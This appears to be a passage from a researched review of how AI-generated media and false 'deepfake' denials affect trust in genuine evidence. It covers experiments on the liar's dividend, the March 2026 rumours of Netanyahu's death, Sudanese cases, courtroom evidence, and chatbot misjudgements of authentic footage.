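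### What changes when the content is AI-generated

None of the studies above tested AI-generated content, and the surveys and experiments on misinformation all took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers have since studied parts of this process for AI, but rarely whether people act differently because of what they believe about others.

Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*. More than four in five expressed some concern that AI would spread misinformation about the election. This concern was more closely linked to following the news, especially on television, than to using AI tools. Worry may also lead people to watch more news, so the survey doesn't prove that television caused the concern.

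Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, summarise an experiment in which Dutch participants read news articles about generative AI. The researchers expected the articles to make readers rely more on journalism, but those who read about the threat of AI-generated disinformation trusted journalism less.

*Echoes of Doubt*, a preregistered experiment with 897 Canadian adults, tested a short video on how people use AI to make political disinformation. The video made both disinformation and real news less credible to viewers. A comparison video about making art with AI produced less scepticism. Both experiments found first-order distrust, meaning that participants themselves trusted news less, but neither shows what participants thought other people believed.

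In *Generative AI Generating Concerns*, Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland in three rounds around the 2024 European Parliament elections, when AI was widely expected to cause trouble. Those who reported seeing more AI-generated disinformation thought the election slightly less fair and were slightly less satisfied with democracy in the EU. Those who reported seeing more AI-generated content of any kind thought the election fairer and were more satisfied with EU democracy.

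Yet in both cases, voters who reported more exposure were also more concerned about AI's threat to the election. If that concern were what undermined faith in elections, faith should have fallen as concern rose. The exposure figures are also hard to interpret, because voters can report only the fakes they noticed or thought they noticed. They would leave out a deepfake that fooled them completely and include a genuine clip they wrongly suspected.

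*Exploring the effects of AI-generated disinformation* (2025) comes closest to testing the whole chain from exposure to political response. It links exposure to AI-generated disinformation with negative emotions and a sense that such material is common. Both are linked to political cynicism, and cynical people were more likely to reject election results or vote for third-party candidates. The research blog Snurb.info describes what appears to be the same study as an online survey of about 1,200 US citizens before the election.

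This finding seems to conflict with the American experiment in which an alarming article left people just as willing to accept results. The difference in method may explain the conflict, since a cynical voter may be quicker both to suspect that posts are AI-generated and to reject the result, without either causing the other. The middle step in this chain is again a first-order belief about how much AI-generated disinformation exists, and no step depends on what voters think others have come to believe.

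Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, designed an experiment to test for cause and effect. They planned to show about 3,500 Australians short scenarios and measure how the use of AI affects confidence in elections and support for democracy.

If AI has affected elections less than people fear, the alarm may be an example of what Harris describes. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that AI's predicted effects did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. They argue that alarm about AI could lower trust and satisfaction with democracy. But their evidence covers only 2024, and AI tools have improved a great deal since, so voters who expect more deception now are not necessarily exaggerating.

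### Taking opponents for bots

People can also misjudge the public by mistaking real people for bots, which are accounts run by software. If a resident takes her neighbours' comments for the work of bots, and does so mainly with comments she dislikes, she will underestimate how many people in the town disagree with her.

Four studies with 1,986 Americans found that people rated political tweets as more bot-like when the tweets came from the other political side. In 2019, participants rated tweets on Twitter from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Liberal tweets averaged 3.69 among Republicans and 3.17 among Democrats. Conservative tweets averaged 4.39 among Democrats and 3.82 among Republicans.

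The researchers repeated the test in 2021 with real tweets from a Russian influence operation and tweets by ordinary people from the same period. Participants could partly tell them apart, rating the Russian tweets 4.26 and the others 3.29. But the partisan gap was just as large for tweets by ordinary people. In another study the same year, participants rated the thousands of tweets that had called the 2020 election fraudulent in support of Trump on a scale from 0 (definitely humans) to 100 (definitely bots). Democrats put them at 59 and Republicans at 43. The parties did not differ significantly on tweets disputing Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016.

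Some of the suspicion may have been accurate, because past bot campaigns mostly targeted conservative networks, but that can't explain why Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the same tweets. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two other samples of Americans. In one, 452 Twitter users tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents rather than see them as a threat to everyone. In the other, 619 people tried to tell human profiles from bots, and their mistakes followed party lines.

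These studies used tweets that people could have written or scheduled without a language model. Since then, accusing someone of posting AI-written text has become common. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, analysed 25 million comments posted on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News between 2023 and 2026. The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "AI slop" or a close variant made up 94% of the insults. Older words for inauthentic posting, such as "shill", did not become similarly common.

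Miklian and Katsos found that features of the writing did not reliably separate AI text from human text. They concluded that people had come to use accusations of AI writing less to detect machines than to decide whose contributions counted. An accusation under a public post also affects everyone who reads it. If someone calls a genuine comment about the bribe recording "slop", a resident who knows that a neighbour wrote the comment may still expect other readers to ignore it.

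People don't always dismiss a message they think a machine wrote. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports experiments on this in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Participants who thought an opposing argument came from an AI were more open to it than those who thought it came from a person. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and they felt less hostile to the other side.

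The difference may depend on whether the AI is presented as a person. An argument that openly comes from an AI has no rival partisan behind it to resent, and it gives no impression of how many people agree, whereas a bot posing as a neighbour does.

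## Does the possibility of fakery help people escape genuine evidence?

The official in the bribe recording can simply say that it is AI-generated instead of having his friends fabricate a clip about a loan. If this helps him, the benefit is called a liar's dividend. He needs no technology to get it, only an audience that knows such fakes exist. Researchers have tested how well such claims work by showing people genuine footage or reports of politicians and then an invented reply.

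### The original argument

Chesney and Citron, the legal scholars who coined the term in *Deep Fakes*, distinguished the liar's dividend from the other harms they listed. Those harms come from convincing people that something happened when it didn't, whereas the liar's dividend comes from denying something that did happen. A guilty person could support the denial with doctored footage that contradicts the accusation, as the official's friends did, but Chesney and Citron thought this was risky wherever journalists or experts could expose the forgery. Calling the genuine footage fake is safer because it leaves no forgery to expose.

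Chesney and Citron also argued that teaching people about deepfakes makes the problem worse, because a better-informed public finds denials more believable. They expected people to use their new doubts selectively, as an excuse to reject footage they disliked.

### What a denial is worth

A simple model shows when a denial should change a reasonable person's mind. Let f be the chance, in the audience's view, that a damaging clip is fake, before the person in it has responded. Let d be the chance that a guilty person denies a genuine clip, and assume that an innocent person always denies a fake one. Denials then come from innocent people in a share f of all cases and from guilty people in a share (1 − f)d. After a denial,

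chance that the clip is genuine = (1 − f)d / ((1 − f)d + f)

| Chance that such a clip is fake (f) | Chance it is genuine, before any response | After a denial, if half the guilty deny | After a denial, if all the guilty deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

If half the guilty deny, a denial lowers the audience's confidence by about 5 percentage points when fakes are rare and by 16 when they make up 30% of such clips. If all the guilty deny, a denial doesn't change the audience's confidence, because they would hear one whether or not the official was guilty. He is still better off denying, because in this model only guilty people stay silent, so silence would amount to a confession. He also benefits from the fakes, since the audience is 70% sure of his guilt when fakes make up 30% of clips, instead of 95% when they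 are rare.

In practice, innocent people sometimes ignore an accusation, which weakens the case against those who say nothing. A denial is evidence of innocence only if the innocent deny more often than the guilty. If both deny equally often, the audience learns nothing from a denial, and if the guilty deny more often, a denial is evidence of guilt.

The share of guilty people who deny should depend on f. Suppose that lying carries a risk of exposure, and that a guilty official will accept the risk only if a denial lowers the public's confidence in his guilt from 100% to 80% or less. When 5% of clips are fake and every guilty official denies, the public remains 95% confident, so lying isn't worth the risk. Some officials then confess, which makes the remaining denials more credible. In equilibrium, a denial leaves the public 80% confident, which happens when about 21% of the guilty deny.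 At f = 0.10 the figure is 44%, and at f = 0.20 every guilty official denies.

Until more than 20% of clips are fake, fakes lead to more denials but don't make any single denial more convincing. Above 20%, the public's confidence in a clip after a denial starts to fall. On these assumptions, the number of people claiming "deepfake" could rise well before any change in how many listeners believe them.

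According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, genuine recordings lose more credibility as synthetic media become more common, and lose less as detectors improve and as more recordings carry a signed record of their origin.

Anyone can invent a written report, but until recently few people could fake a convincing video. If audiences reason roughly as the model assumes, a false denial should work better against text than against video, and this difference should shrink as people learn how easy video is to fake.

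### Five experiments with real scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on false denials, conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. Some participants saw a short video of the remark and others read a transcript. In four of the experiments, the researchers compared people who read an invented reply from the politician with people who saw no reply.

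The replies came in two versions, both modelled on real politicians' statements. One appealed to uncertainty, claiming that the story was false and that it is hard to know what is true these days. The other blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each reply raised support compared with silence in the two experiments that used video as well as text.

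| Date and evidence | Reply appealing to uncertainty | Reply blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021, text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021, video | Not significant | Not significant |
| November 2022, text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022, video | Not significant | +0.14 |

Two more experiments used only text. Across all four experiments, support rose significantly in seven of the eight comparisons with silence. The weakest effect came from the appeal to uncertainty in May 2021, which raised support by only 0.08.

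In the February 2021 text experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. That drop in opposition doesn't mean support rose by the same amount. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* gives the full spread of answers, and in November 2022 most of the movement among independents was towards the neutral middle of the scale. The appeal to uncertainty cut the share of independents opposed to the politician from 58% to 46% but raised the share in favour only from 11% to 13%. Such a shift would do little for a politician who needs to win votes, but it would help an official who only needs angry people to stay at home a good deal.

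The gap between text and video fits the model, and so does the one success against video, which came in the later experiment. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and recruited from a different survey panel. Any of these changes could have produced the result. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, which summarises the research, also suggests that false claims of deepfakes may work better as awareness grows.

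The comparison between text and video has another weakness. Politicians in the text condition said only that the story was false, while those in the video condition had to say that someone had made a deepfake of them. People may have doubted this accusation because it was more elaborate, as well as because they trusted the video.

Schiff and colleagues expected the denials to reduce trust in the media, but they found no significant drop compared with silence. Trust was already low among participants who saw no reply, only 23% to 33% of whom said they trusted the media. One denial by a retired politician may be too little to lower it further.

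The researchers also tested fact-checking as a remedy. In May 2021, some participants read the appeal to uncertainty followed by a short statement from a nonpartisan fact-checking organisation that it had found evidence the politician did make the comments. The gain in support disappeared, falling from 0.08 to −0.01. In terms of the model, an independent check replaces the audience's general suspicion of such stories with evidence about this particular story.

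This was an easy test, though, because the gain was small to begin with, the politicians had left office, and the fact-checks went unanswered. A serving politician could respond with another denial.

### Would an ordinary denial work as well?

Politicians benefited from denying scandals long before they could blame AI, so part of the liar's dividend may come from denial itself. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues compared three replies to a scandal reported in text, with 2,996 participants: the politician apologised, denied the remark without mentioning misinformation, or appealed to uncertainty.

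The appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology. The simple denial raised it by 0.05, but neither that increase nor the difference between the two denials was statistically significant. Schiff and colleagues conclude that liars today may gain little more than liars did in the past. They also suggest that a simple denial may have become more effective now that people have heard of fake news, in which case comparing the two denials would miss that change.

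Their experiments measure what a politician gains by calling a video fake, but not what he gains from fakes being common, which in the model is the fall in confidence from 95% to 70%. They can't measure that fall because everyone in them lived in the same information environment. Suppose a third of viewers already suspect a genuine video before the politician says anything. Those viewers would be in both the group that saw no reply and the group that read a denial, so comparing the groups wouldn't capture their suspicion. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* studies this kind of unprompted suspicion in Sudan.

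### A denial against video in 2024

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that false denials fail against video, because many of the American participants had found the earlier clips somewhat familiar. People tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of slurred speech by one of two American state politicians. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media along with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

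The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. On the scale for manipulation, 4 means undecided.

| Politician and reply | Leadership ability | How far the video seemed manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Republican, deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Democrat, apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Democrat, deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim raised ratings of leadership by 1.22 points, about one standard deviation. That is about ten times the advantage over an apology in the American text experiment, although the scandal, the audience and the question all differed. The participants had no stake in the outcome and probably no earlier opinion of either politician, which may have made them easier to sway. Compared with the apology, the claim had no significant effect on trust in the media, whereas in the American text experiment it lowered trust by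 0.12 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that an apology may raise trust by confirming that the press was right.

Grohmann and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain came from suspicion that the video was fake. The claim raised that suspicion by 0.94 points, and each point of suspicion was associated with leadership ratings 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2 points, so suspicion accounts for about a sixth of the gain.

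That sixth is uncertain, since the margin of error around the 0.20 runs from about 0.08 to 0.37, or 6% to 30% of the total. The researchers also didn't assign suspicion at random, so people who liked the politician for other reasons may have been more willing to call the video fake. On the other hand, a single question measures suspicion imperfectly, which tends to hide part of its effect. Still, the data suggest that doubt about the video was not the main reason the claim worked.

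### What an apology does to the estimate

The German experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and this affects how to read the 1.22. A comparison with an apology combines two differences:

claim − apology = (claim − silence) + (silence − apology)

Comparing the lie with an apology exaggerates what the lie achieves if apologizing makes a politician look worse than silence would, and understates it if apologizing wins back some sympathy.

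In the American experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by an average of 0.17 over silence and by 0.10 over an apology. The difference suggests that an apology raised support by about 0.07 over silence, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples at different times. Comparing the appeal with an apology therefore probably understates the dividend, at least for offensive remarks.

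The German scandal may have worked the other way. A transcript of an offensive remark leaves little to interpret, but slurred speech can come from illness, medication or exhaustion. Viewers who heard nothing further might have given the politician the benefit of the doubt, and an apology would remove that doubt. Some of the 1.22 would then be a penalty for confessing rather than a reward for lying.

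The apology may also have made people less likely to think the video was fake than silence would have, because it implied that the video was genuine. If so, the 0.94-point gap reflects both reassurance from the apology and doubt from the claim.

Grohmann and colleagues compared denial with an apology because apologizing was the customary response to video evidence before deepfakes, when denial was hardly feasible. That is the right comparison for a politician deciding whether to confess or lie. To measure how far the lie misleads the public, researchers need to compare it with a group that heard no response. The American video experiments included such a group and found much smaller effects.

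### When somebody else cries fake

Third parties can also falsely dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine but little-known video of Frans Timmermans, a European commissioner, promoting the EU's climate programme. Some participants then read an invented fact-check, which either claimed that the video contained inaccurate statements or called it a deepfake made by the "climate lobby". A comparison group saw no accusation.

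Both accusations made the genuine video less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, viewers who saw no fact-check rated its credibility at 4.37 out of 7, compared with 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the accusation of deepfakery. In the main experiment, the effect lasted at least three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it lowered the video's credibility about as much. People can apparently reject an accusation and still keep some of the doubt it raised, much as viewers of obvious fakes still thought less of the politicians in them.

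The size of the effect is uncertain, because two groups that had seen the same material in the first round also gave significantly different ratings. Some of the differences between groups were therefore due to chance.

Viewers doubted the video, but their support for the climate programme did not change, perhaps because they had formed their opinions from many other sources. Almost the reverse happened in the American experiments, where support for the politician clearly rose but belief in the scandal often didn't change. People's doubt about a recording and their forgiveness of the person in it can evidently change separately, and it matters for the liar's dividend which of them a denial changes.

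### Support without disbelief

Schiff and colleagues expected the appeal to uncertainty to work by making people doubt the scandal, but in three of their experiments they found no significant change in belief. They had asked whether the "story about the politician" was true, which participants might have taken to mean either the scandal or the politician's account of it. In November 2022 they asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words. After a written report, 44% of those who saw no reply believed it, compared with 36% of those who read the appeal to uncertainty and 35% of those who read the attack on opponents.

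False denials can produce first-order distrust of a written report, but the fall in belief looks too small to explain the gain in support. Belief fell by about 0.15 standard deviations, while support rose by an average of 0.17 for one reply and 0.21 for the other across the text experiments. For doubt to explain all of the gain, a change of one standard deviation in belief would have to shift support by more than one standard deviation, and few attitudes are linked that tightly. Random error in answers to a single question could hide part of the fall in belief, so doubt may explain more of the gain than these figures suggest, but probably not all of it.

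The participants' own answers are also hard to reconcile. In May 2021, 42% of those who believed the politician's denial said it had affected their support, compared with 8% of those who did not. Yet people who believed the denial were no less likely to believe the scandal. Some may not have thought the two answers through, and others may have been expressing loyalty rather than reporting a belief.

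A denial could raise support without persuading anyone. It could rally the politician's own side, or signal that he is a fighter who shares his voters' suspicion of the press. Rallying can't explain the whole increase, because the attack on opponents also raised support by 0.17 among people who favoured the other party, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own party. Denying an offensive remark also disowns it, and voters in both parties who are sure that the politician said it may still prefer someone who is ashamed of it to someone who says nothing.

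A denial could also work by changing what supporters expect of each other. Suppose a party member believes a scandal is real and would like to drop the politician, but only if other members do too, because she would lose friends by leaving alone. Once the politician calls the story fake, she may expect the others to believe him and decide to stay. Her support then depends on higher-order distrust, because she accepts the genuine evidence but expects others to doubt it. If enough members reason this way, the politician keeps his party's support even though few members believe him.

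Neither the American nor the German experiments can separate the effect of expectations about others from rallying or signalling, because the researchers never asked participants what they thought other people believed. They could ask participants how many others they think accepted the denial, then tell half of them the true figure. If support fell when people learned that hardly anyone had believed the politician, expectations about others must have been sustaining it. If support stayed the same, rallying, signalling or disowning the remark would be better explanations.

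Online surveys are also poorly suited to detecting a higher-order effect. A participant answers in private and loses nothing by saying that she would abandon the politician, so she has little reason to care what others think. The member who fears losing her friends does have a reason, as does the resident deciding whether to face the official at the council meeting. If a denial works mainly by discouraging people who won't act alone, these experiments would miss most of its effect.

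### A denial that everyone hears

A politician's denial has an advantage over a rumour because it is usually public, so each listener has to consider how it affected everyone else.

Suppose it is common knowledge that 80% of the town accepts the bribe recording, and the official then announces that it is AI-generated. The announcement changes the minds of 8% of residents, about the same as the fall in belief in the American text experiment. That leaves 72%, well above the half that a protest needs. But if residents guess that it changed the minds of 35%, they expect a turnout of at most 45%, and nobody goes. The official escapes the protest because residents overestimate how many others the announcement persuaded.

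There is some reason to expect such mistakes, because studies have found that Americans overestimate how many people believe false statements. The official's denial is a false statement, and anyone who believes it must reject the recording. Residents who overestimate how many of their neighbours believe the denial would therefore also overestimate how many doubt the recording.

The official's denial differs from the statements in those studies because everyone can see why he would make it. A resident may think her neighbours gullible about health rumours but able to recognise a guilty man's excuse. She would then expect them to disbelieve the denial, as she does, and it would do little to keep her at home. Whether residents expect their neighbours to believe the excuse probably depends on how plausible it sounds to the residents themselves, and each improvement in AI video makes it sound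 more plausible, even to someone certain that this recording is genuine.

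## What happened when genuine recordings were taken for fakes?

Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, spent part of March 2026 trying to prove that he was alive. Doubt about genuine footage worked against him because he was telling the truth, whereas it helped the politicians in the experiments on false denials, who were hiding something.

### Six fingers

The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced the rumour for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On 9 March, posts claimed that an Iranian strike had killed Netanyahu's brother, and showed footage unrelated to the family. Two American envoys cancelled a trip to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a military meeting. The same day, someone posted an apparently AI-generated video of a man resembling him lying on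 rubble. The rumour began with ordinary false stories and at least one likely fake, before anyone disputed a genuine recording.

In one frame of Netanyahu's 12 March press conference, the edge of his palm looked like a sixth finger. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, says that a post on X pointing this out drew nearly five million views. Posters argued that the extra finger showed the video was AI-generated, and that he must therefore be dead. Fact-checkers quickly showed that he had five fingers on each hand. Extra fingers were also an outdated clue, because advanced generators now rarely produce them.

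Some users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about the hand and got conflicting answers that either side could quote. In one reply, Grok called the hand a classic sign of AI. In another, which appears in IBTimes UK's *The Sixth Finger Theory*, it attributed the odd shape to the camera angle and rejected the theory.

### The café video

On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee near Jerusalem. An aide asked him about rumours that he was dead, and he held up both hands to show his fingers. Reuters matched the interior to older pictures of the café (*Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, 2026). The café published its own photographs of the visit.

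Doubters said that the prime minister's coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, quoted a reply in which Grok was "100 per cent sure" that the clip was a deepfake. Grok's main reasons were that a prime minister would not discuss military operations in a café and that the post the user had asked about described the clip as unreleased AI technology. The second reason treated the accusation that the clip was fake as evidence that it was.

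One detection tool rated the café video of Netanyahu 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, while other tools found the opposite. The deepfake detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI. Researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but established that the date on the screen was in 2026. For *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chowdhury (2026) sent the video to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which is run by the human rights organisation WITNESS and passes disputed recordings to forensic experts. Three independent teams concluded that the video was very likely authentic. They traced some of the supposed flaws to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and to the phone's portrait mode.

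Netanyahu posted another video on 16 March, of himself chatting with people outdoors. Doubters noticed that his ring seemed to vanish in some frames, and X users attached a Community Note warning that the footage was fake. On 17 March he appeared with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and joked that they were shaking hands with five fingers each. Grok called this clip satirical AI content. Two days later a user claimed that a shirt cuff exposed another speech as AI. Thompson (2026) pointed out in *Exposed Shirt Cuff Does NOT Prove Netanyahu Video Is AI Generated* that the government had broadcast that speech live.

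### Why more videos didn't help

Some of this doubt was understandable. Reuters' *Netanyahu shares video from cafe to dispel death rumours* (2026) reports that journalists had limited access to Netanyahu and that his office distributed the footage. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) cites the lab's earlier finding that an Israeli-backed campaign had spread AI videos urging Iranians to rise up against their rulers.

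Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that Netanyahu is dead, and is sure that his office would post a perfect fake video if he were. She is also sure that he would post a video if he were alive, so the café clip leaves her estimate at 10%, as would any further clips from the same office. The café's photographs are better evidence, because its staff would have to join the deception. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that they would, and is sure that they would post pictures of a real visit, the photographs lower her estimate from 10% to about 0.1%.

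People who think the government would lie and could fake the footage can therefore reasonably keep believing a rumour, however many official videos they see. That belief is harder to defend in people who had seen the café's pictures. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, thinks many doubters started from their conclusion and, when someone disproved one piece of evidence, moved on to the next without reconsidering.

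### Who believed what?

Nobody knows how many people thought Netanyahu was dead. A monitoring tool counted 218,580 uses of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but a phrase search also picks up jokes and corrections. We also can't tell from a single nine-day total whether doubt grew after each video. Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him, but this is an interpretation. It is documented that every new video met new accusations, some of which reached very large audiences.

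Viewers could see signs of other people's doubts. Grok's replies appeared in public threads. The Community Note on the outdoor video was closer to a public signal, because it sat directly under the post. The Free Press Journal's *Israeli PM Benjamin Netanyahu Debunks Death Rumours, Sips Coffee, Shows 5 Fingers* reports that the American commentator Candace Owens asked on X why Netanyahu's office was "releasing and deleting fake AI videos". Even someone who recognised the café and had no doubts herself would have had good reason to think that many others were unconvinced.

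Netanyahu himself is the clearest case of a person acting on such an expectation. He knew he was alive, but he made the café video because of what he thought other people believed, and he raised five fingers to answer a specific doubt he attributed to them. His reply also had a drawback, since anyone who had missed the rumour now learned from the prime minister that others took it seriously. Neither Tuquero nor Chowdhury describes a viewer who accepted the videos but behaved differently because others did not. The case therefore shows how such an expectation can form, but gives little evidence of harm to collective decisions.

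### When an honest speaker pays

A liar's dividend benefits the person in the recording, but here the doubt hurt him and helped his opponents, including the Iranian state media that had aired the rumours. This happened without a guilty person denying anything, and the doubters may have been sincere. The closest experiment is the Dutch one in which a third party's false accusation made a genuine speech less credible.

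Netanyahu had a press office, an ambassador and the world's news agencies to help him respond, but a witness who films a missile strike has none of these. Sam Gregory, who runs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that human rights groups now have footage authenticated before anyone disputes it, because they assume that opponents will call damaging evidence AI-generated. The groups trust their own footage because they know where it came from, but they spend time and money on authentication because of what they expect others to say and believe. This is higher-order distrust with a measurable cost, although Gregory gave no figure for it.

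Doubt about real events can also arise when no one is lying. In an interview about WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), Gregory described how people use AI to make a playful image of a real protest and others share it as a photograph. When someone notices that it is synthetic, some people conclude that the protest never happened. A detection tool may also flag a genuine picture because someone sharpened it with AI.

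After a wartime strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed children, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack that AFP judged very likely AI-generated. Chopra found that few people online seemed troubled by the picture, but it gave anyone who wanted to deny the deaths a likely fake to point to.

### Two recordings from Sudan

A case like Netanyahu's arose early in Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023. Supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. The Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports surveyed people about the claim, and *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports the results. Of 378 people who had seen a later video of him, 52.6% believed it was real, and the other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

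About half of the video's viewers hesitated to accept it. Someone who accepted it and expected that much doubt from others would have been right, so correcting their view of the others would not have helped. AI was only partly responsible for the doubt, because other stories claimed that the footage showed a twin, a stand-in or even a humanoid robot. Many people also wanted the story to be true. A third of the 557 people who answered another question had felt happy at the news.

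The researcher Eilaf Mohamed then compared reactions to a deepfake with reactions to a genuine conversation falsely called AI-generated. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol had dismissed a leak of one of his conversations as AI-generated, and investigators had found it genuine. Mohamed collected about a hundred of the most-liked comments under each post and labelled them by hand, in three passes.

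| | Gould's post | Ardol's post |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | AI-generated | Genuine |
| What the post said about it | Genuine | AI-generated |
| Comments analysed | 106 | 105 |
| Comments that distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Comments that trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |

Commenters rejected both false claims, but not mainly because they could hear whether a voice was synthetic. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrusting Gould's post concerned AI or fakery, while 37% concerned Gould's motives or reputation. Another 16.4%, or about 24 comments based on Mohamed's percentages, came from people who accepted or did not dispute the recording but objected to how Gould had described it. Together with the ten comments that trusted the post outright, this suggests that up to a third of the commenters may have taken the fake for genuine.

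The recording itself mattered more in Ardol's case. Just over a third of the reasons people gave for rejecting his excuse were that AI could not yet produce such a conversation, with its overlapping voices and background noise. People also cited his reputation or told him to stand by his words. Better voice cloning has since weakened the argument about overlapping voices, so the same excuse might work better today.

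Comments are a poor measure of what the public believes because the people who write them are unusually engaged, and X's algorithm may have shown each post mainly to people with a particular view. Mohamed also studied only one post of each kind, about different men in different years. The comments are better evidence of what other readers saw. Anyone who scrolled down from Ardol's excuse would have learned that hardly anyone there accepted it. Public replies to a lie can thus show each reader that others saw through it too.

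### In court

Unlike residents at a council meeting, a judge who finds a recording genuine can act on that finding without guessing whether others agree. A false claim of fakery can still delay a case, as Dashti argues, because answering it may require the original file, the device, platform records and an expert. A defence team without such resources may also be unable to challenge a recording that really is fake.

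Dashti proposes that the International Criminal Court deal with such objections in three stages. The side offering a recording would first explain where it came from and how investigators kept it. The side objecting would then have to point to something specific, such as a missing original or inconsistent versions, because a general claim that videos can be deepfaked would not be enough. The judges would order a closer examination only after that, in proportion to how much the case depends on the recording.

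The court's statute, however, forbids placing any burden of proof on the accused. Dashti replies that giving a reason for doubt requires much less than proving that a recording is fake, and that the requirement should be lighter when the prosecution holds the files the defence would need. He applies the idea to a 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, which concerned executions shown in social media videos. Under the proposal, an accused person could not dispute such videos merely by saying that AI exists.

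A genuine recording can be mistaken for a fake without anyone lying. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe a video used as evidence in proceedings against protesters in Georgia. Detection software flagged it as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a detail, which experts recognised as ordinary edits. Here the false alarm could have helped the accused, but the same error could discredit a video that clears a defendant.

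Courts also receive actual fakes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) recount in *Can You Trust What You See?* that a California court penalised a party for submitting an AI-generated video of a supposed witness. In their experiment, 136 non-experts judged images like those in everyday disputes, such as photographs of damaged cars and spoiled food. The participants judged 64.8% of the images correctly, but did no better than chance on images from the two best generators.

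Tan and colleagues gave the same images to four AI models. None of the models called a genuine photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. Grok, which was not among the four, made the opposite mistake with Netanyahu and took a genuine recording for a fake. The models in the test did not face a crowd insisting that the photographs were fake.

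### How often do people call genuine material fake?

The best available count comes from a submission by WITNESS (2026) to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. It reported that about a third of the cases sent to WITNESS's Rapid Response Force were authentic recordings that politicians or confused members of the public had labelled AI. In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana said that a genuine recording of his own campaign speech was doctored. Gregory has also described the third as cases in which people flatly deny that an event happened, but the submission's wording is broader and includes people who were honestly mistaken.

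The figure is also of little use for estimating how often genuine material in general meets such claims. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send WITNESS important recordings that they cannot authenticate themselves. If 100 of 300 such cases are genuine, those 100 could come from ten thousand genuine recordings or from ten million. Wojciak and anlen, both of WITNESS, write that false accusations against authentic material are growing faster than AI manipulation, but they give no numbers for either.

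Grok has also made this mistake when there was no rumour for it to repeat. In March 2026, its replies to users described a real photograph of a large fire in Glasgow as AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Errors like this could add to the number of disputed recordings even where nobody has a motive to dispute them.

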